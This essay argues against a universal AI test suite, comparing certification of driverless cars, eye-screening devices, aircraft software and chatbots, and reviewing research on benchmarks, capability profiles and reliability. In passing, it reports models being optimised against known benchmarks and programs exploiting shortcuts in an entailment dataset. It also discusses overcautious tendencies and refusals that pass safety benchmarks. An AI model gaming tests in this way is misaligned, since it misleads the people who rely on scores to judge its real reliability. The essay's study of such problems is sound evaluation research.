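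The commitment can prevent some of this on its own, and it costs almost nothing. Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw their cases after training, but an outsider normally can't tell when a company stopped changing its model. If the company publishes the commitment before the assessor draws the cases, the model can't have learned from them. Every later update has a new code, so customers can see that the old score no longer applies. If the company also has to register each attempt before it sees the result, outsiders can count the failures.

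The commitment has to cover a chatbot's standing instructions, filters and tools as well as the model's parameters. It can cover all of these because they are files or programs, but it can't cover the people a system relies on. When a Waymo in Austin queried a remote assistant about whether it had stopped for a school bus, even a perfect proof that the car was running the tested software would not have changed the assistant's answer.

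## Why one test suite cannot serve all these systems: the argument and the objections

Testers of cars, eye-screening devices, aircraft software and chatbots count different failures, in different units, against limits that different people chose.

| System | What counts as a failure | Counted per | Threshold | Who set it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars (Waymo) | A crash that kills or seriously injures someone | Mile | The rate for average human drivers, 0.21 per million miles | Researchers and the company | 271.3 million miles on public roads, at 0.01 per million |
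| Diagnostic software (IDx-DR) | A missed case of eye disease, or a false alarm | Patient | 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | The maker, with advice from the FDA | A trial with full results for 819 people: 87.4% and 89.5% |
| Aircraft software | An error that contributes to the loss of the aircraft | Flight hour | 1 in a billion for each catastrophic failure condition, but no number for the software | Aviation regulators | Records of how the developers wrote, checked and tested the code |
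| Chatbots (AILuminate) | A reply that breaks the benchmark's rules | Prompt | For "Good", at most 1.5 times the rate of a reference system | MLCommons, an industry association | 12,000 secret prompts, with language models as graders |

A rate per mile cannot be converted into a rate per patient. Each row also covers only one kind of failure. Driving past a stopped school bus would need its own row, with stopped buses as the unit. So would a sepsis alarm that is right about the patient but comes too late.

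These differences don't yet prove that a common test is impossible. Countries once used different units of length and later agreed on the metre. The case against a universal suite has to show that a similar agreement wouldn't help.

### The argument

A clinic that buys an eye-screening device wants to know how often the device will miss disease in the clinic's own patients. A score on 1,000 particular photographs isn't enough to establish that. A useful certificate is therefore a claim about failures in use, and the test is evidence for that claim.

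What counts as a failure depends on the task. A chatbot that refuses a request passes AILuminate, but a sepsis alarm that stays silent when a patient is sick has failed. A car that stops whenever its software is unsure may be safe in a side street and dangerous on a motorway. A test suite needs a rule for scoring a system that gives no answer, and no single rule is right for all three.

The same output can be an improvement in one product and a failure in another. ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (2024), an outline for a proposed standard on reliability, describes a product that relies on a language model from a commercial service. The service always supplies the latest version, and newer versions have generally done the work better. But some updates changed the form of the answers, and the rest of the product stopped working, even though a test of the language model alone could have shown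 an improvement.

The mix of inputs then decides how often failures happen. Suppose system A is right in 99% of common cases and 70% of rare ones. If a share $r$ of the cases is rare, its accuracy is

$$0.99(1-r) + 0.70r = 0.99 - 0.29r$$

The system scores 97.6% when 5% of cases are rare and 87.4% when 40% are. If the pass mark is 95%, it should pass for the first use and fail for the second, but a suite with one fixed mix of cases can give only one verdict.

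A fixed mix can't reliably rank systems either. Suppose system B is right in 96% of common cases and 90% of rare ones. With 5% rare cases it scores 95.7% and loses to A, but with 40% it scores 93.6% and wins easily. The two systems score the same when about 13% of cases are rare. Testers can avoid the problem by reporting results for common and rare cases separately, as TÜV AUSTRIA does with red and blue parts. But each buyer then has to supply the mix for their own domain of use, so no single score applies to all of them.

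Finally, the tolerable failure rate depends on the harm and on what people would do without the system. A missed case of slow eye disease may be found at the next screening, while braking late can kill someone immediately. A device that catches 87% of cases and is used on every patient finds more disease than a perfect specialist who sees half the patients, but less than a perfect specialist who sees 95% of them. One clinic should therefore use a device that another should reject, even though its failure rate is the same in both.

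A test suite has one scoring rule, one mix of cases and one pass mark. It can support certificates only for uses that share all three, which a car and a chatbot don't. Two eye-screening devices for the same patients may well share them, and in that case a common test would be a good idea.

Another weakness of a fixed public suite is that developers can train for it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that AI companies optimise their models against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that human intelligence tests don't have. Systems can also exploit a suite without anyone intending it. Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, describes a data set of sentence pairs for which programs had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The programs did fairly well, but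 researchers later found that a program could often get the answer from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the contradictions had often just added a "not".

Keeping the questions secret and adding new cases can reduce this problem, so it is the least important part of the argument. The other parts would apply even to a suite that nobody had seen.

### One suite with every test in it

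Somebody could put the road scenarios, the retinal photographs and the dangerous prompts into one enormous suite, but deciding how to use it would be difficult.

If every system gets a total score, a car's good marks on traffic law can make up for late braking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this kind of averaging even for a single type of system. It scores AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on several aspects of reliability, but keeps safety out of the overall score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a good average.

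If every system has to pass every part instead, no eye-screening device can be certified, because it would fail the driving part. The remaining option is for each system to take only the part that matches its use, with that part's own threshold, which makes the suite a catalogue of separate suites. A good catalogue would save developers from inventing their own tests and help buyers compare products. But a certificate would still have to state which part the system passed, and each new use would need a new part.

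### Whether general ability predicts the rest

A more serious objection comes from psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise the pattern with a single number for general intelligence. If the same were true of AI systems, testers could measure a system's general ability once and predict its performance across all tasks.

Language models' scores on different benchmarks do rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one underlying factor explained 75% of the variation in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similarly dominant factor in 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with software tools. Those four did not meet the criterion Zhu had set in advance for a separate ability.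 When Zhu predicted models' scores on one of these four from their average on the other eleven benchmarks, the prediction explained about 77% of the differences between models.

So a buyer with no other evidence should pay attention to general scores. But some of the pattern exists because newer models are better at nearly everything, and buyers usually compare models released at about the same time. Release date explained about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. Zhu's predictions were also slightly better with three factors than with a single average, but only with the simpler statistical methods, which fitted best.

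A single score also misses specialisation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds such a score and finds it a good predictor, but cites an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on this component, typically Anthropic's Claude models, are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. Krakauer reports that the general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason step by step arrived. The first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, so the drop could be chance.

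Precision is a bigger problem. Zhu's single-average prediction was typically off by 0.47 standard deviations, which is about 5 points on a benchmark where models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. That can help someone choose between two models, but it can't show whether a system fails once in 100 cases or once in 1,000. The method also only predicts scores on one benchmark from scores on others. Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance in real professional work, and an eye-screening device can't take these tests.

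### Capability profiles

Researchers have tried replacing the single number with a profile. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for what a question demands, including logical reasoning, social understanding and several kinds of knowledge. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 on every scale. A puzzle about what somebody falsely believes might get a 4 for social understanding and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

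The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and gave them to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. A model will probably fail a question that demands more than its ability on some scale, and its ability profile helps explain why.

For the predictions themselves, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to estimate its chance of success from a question's ratings. They measured the result by AUROC, here the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher estimate than one it gets wrong:

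| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

This improves on an average benchmark score, which gives every question the same estimate and so has an AUROC of 0.5. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the method, claims "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 preprint, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, not the share of predictions that are right.

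The predictions get worse as the questions become less familiar, and a universal suite would have to work on the least familiar ones. A gap of 4 percentage points is also 40 times a permitted failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Another problem is that ability is defined as the level of difficulty at which a model has even odds of success, while a certificate usually has to show where a system almost never fails. Suppose each extra level of difficulty divides a model's odds of success by 7. A model with an ability of 5 has even odds at level 5, but its odds reach 999 to 1 only about 3.5 levels lower, near level 1.5. This estimate also assumes that the curve holds for easy questions, yet Zhou and colleagues themselves note that models can solve very hard mathematics problems and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic.

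Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, applied the idea to jobs. They profiled six AI models on about 19,500 benchmark questions and asked 410 employees which mental abilities mattered most in their work. Then they combined the profiles and the survey answers into a suitability score for each model on 18 activities, from coding to building rapport.

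Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, and the order of the other models changed little. This consistency is weak evidence for the objection, because the employees named much the same abilities for nearly every activity, mainly planning, memory and language, so the scores had little chance to differ. The scores also compare models without giving a probability of success, since the employees said how important an ability was, not how much of it the work required. Prunty and colleagues offer the method as a way to decide what to try first, and say it doesn't replace a pilot.

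### Tendencies and consistency

Ability isn't the only thing that determines whether a system succeeds. Suppose a system can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious system takes the first and a reckless one takes the last, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use this example to introduce a formula for tendencies such as caution:

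$$P(\text{success}) \propto \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-l)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(u-\theta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the range that suits the task, and $a$ controls how sharply success falls outside that range. The first factor is small if the system has too little of the tendency, and the second is small if it has too much. A system can't have too much of an ordinary ability, so for abilities only the first factor matters.

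In experiments on six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted success better from abilities and tendencies together than from either alone. This counts against a universal pass mark, because the right range for a tendency such as caution depends on the task. A sepsis alarm should go off on moderate suspicion, but a car that braked hard on moderate suspicion would cause crashes.

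An average score also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts. The first always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the others, while the second has a 50% chance of completing each task. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and score consistency on it as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs. The first agent gets 1 on every task and the second gets 0. An employer could use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do.

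Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. They also found the same four concerns in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control: consistent behaviour, tolerance of faults and changed conditions, predictable failure, and limits on harm. This overlap is a good reason to ask about all four concerns for every system. But the answers come from running a particular agent on particular tasks, and each industry still has to decide how much inconsistency or harm it will accept.

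### Exams for people

Society lets people do dangerous work after they pass exams, so perhaps AI systems could qualify in the same way. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) counts a licence among the capabilities of an autonomous system, because it signals that someone has evaluated the system against established standards.

But people don't get a universal licence either. A medical degree doesn't qualify a surgeon to fly an airliner. Exams are also only part of the process. New doctors work under supervision for years, and learner drivers practise with somebody beside them. The comparison supports separate tests for AI systems that do separate jobs, followed by a period of supervised use.

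Exams for people also leave out many basic abilities because examiners can assume that candidates have them. Nobody checks whether a candidate for a medical licence knows that patients sometimes forget to mention symptoms. Davis argues that an AI system may lack these abilities. Some of Davis's examples are out of date, such as the claim that a program might pass a school science test and be unable to say whether a watermelon can fold, but the general point still holds. In the Oxford trial, people who used chatbots with excellent medical knowledge were no better at deciding what to do than people who used their usual methods.

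Someone could reasonably object that it is unfair to demand a measured failure rate from software when nobody measures a doctor's before granting a licence. Sifakis says safety-critical systems need failure rates of about 1 in 100 million hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works only 80,000 hours, so no exam or apprenticeship could show that anybody is that reliable.

There are good reasons to hold software to a higher standard than people in high-stakes uses. An examiner's mistake puts one bad driver on the road, whereas Waymo's school-bus fault affected 3,067 cars. A person can also lose their licence or go to court, but Sifakis notes that it is less clear who should be held responsible for what an AI system does.

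### A standard that does apply to every system

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, is an international testing document for all AI systems. It contains a method for choosing tests but no shared set of test cases, so its existence does not disprove the argument.

Under the specification, testers list what could go wrong, rank the problems by estimated likelihood and seriousness, and choose a test or another remedy for each. If an eye-screening device might have learned from unrepresentative patients, they can check how well its training data represents the patients it will screen. If a chatbot might change after release, they can keep testing it in service. ISO/IEC adds two stages to the usual ones for software testing, one for the quality of the data and one for the trained model before developers connect it to the rest of the system.

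Some of the most basic checks, such as whether the software installs properly or recovers after a breakdown, could be much the same for many products. Other parts of the same series deal separately with deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave and with systems that answer written prompts.

Even a shared statistical method can need different formulas for different systems. The ISO/IEC outline on reliability cites a study that compared several curves for how the rate at which test drivers took over from self-driving cars changed over time. One type of curve fitted the records of Waymo and Cruise, another Pony AI's, and a third Zoox's. The outline suggests that the amount of data, the speeds and the kinds of street may explain the difference.

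### Two theorems that prove too much

People who argue against universal tests sometimes cite two mathematical results. Both are true, but neither supports the conclusion.

Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, no checking program can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never printing a certain warning, unless all programs have that property or none do. To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "clear of conflict". Take any program, silence its output and add an instruction at the end to print those words. The new program prints them exactly when the original finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

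The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about one particular program. A network like those in ACAS Xu does a fixed number of calculations and stops, and Katz and colleagues proved several properties of such networks. A certifier can also reject any system that is too hard to analyse, which the checker in the theorem isn't allowed to do. A tester can still estimate a failure rate by sampling. The theorem also applies to a single property as much as to a thousand, so it can't be the reason why a test for eye disease is possible and a test for everything isn't.

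The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, show that every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose two new patients could each be sick or healthy, which gives four possible combinations. A program that predicts that the first is sick and the second healthy gets both right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in the last. It averages one right out of two, as does every other prediction.

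Real problems aren't a random draw from all possible ones. Damaged retinas resemble one another, which is why a program that has studied some of them can recognise more. If every pattern of diagnoses were equally likely, a device that had judged 299 photographs correctly would still have only an even chance of judging the next one correctly, and a test for a single disease would be as uninformative as a test for everything.
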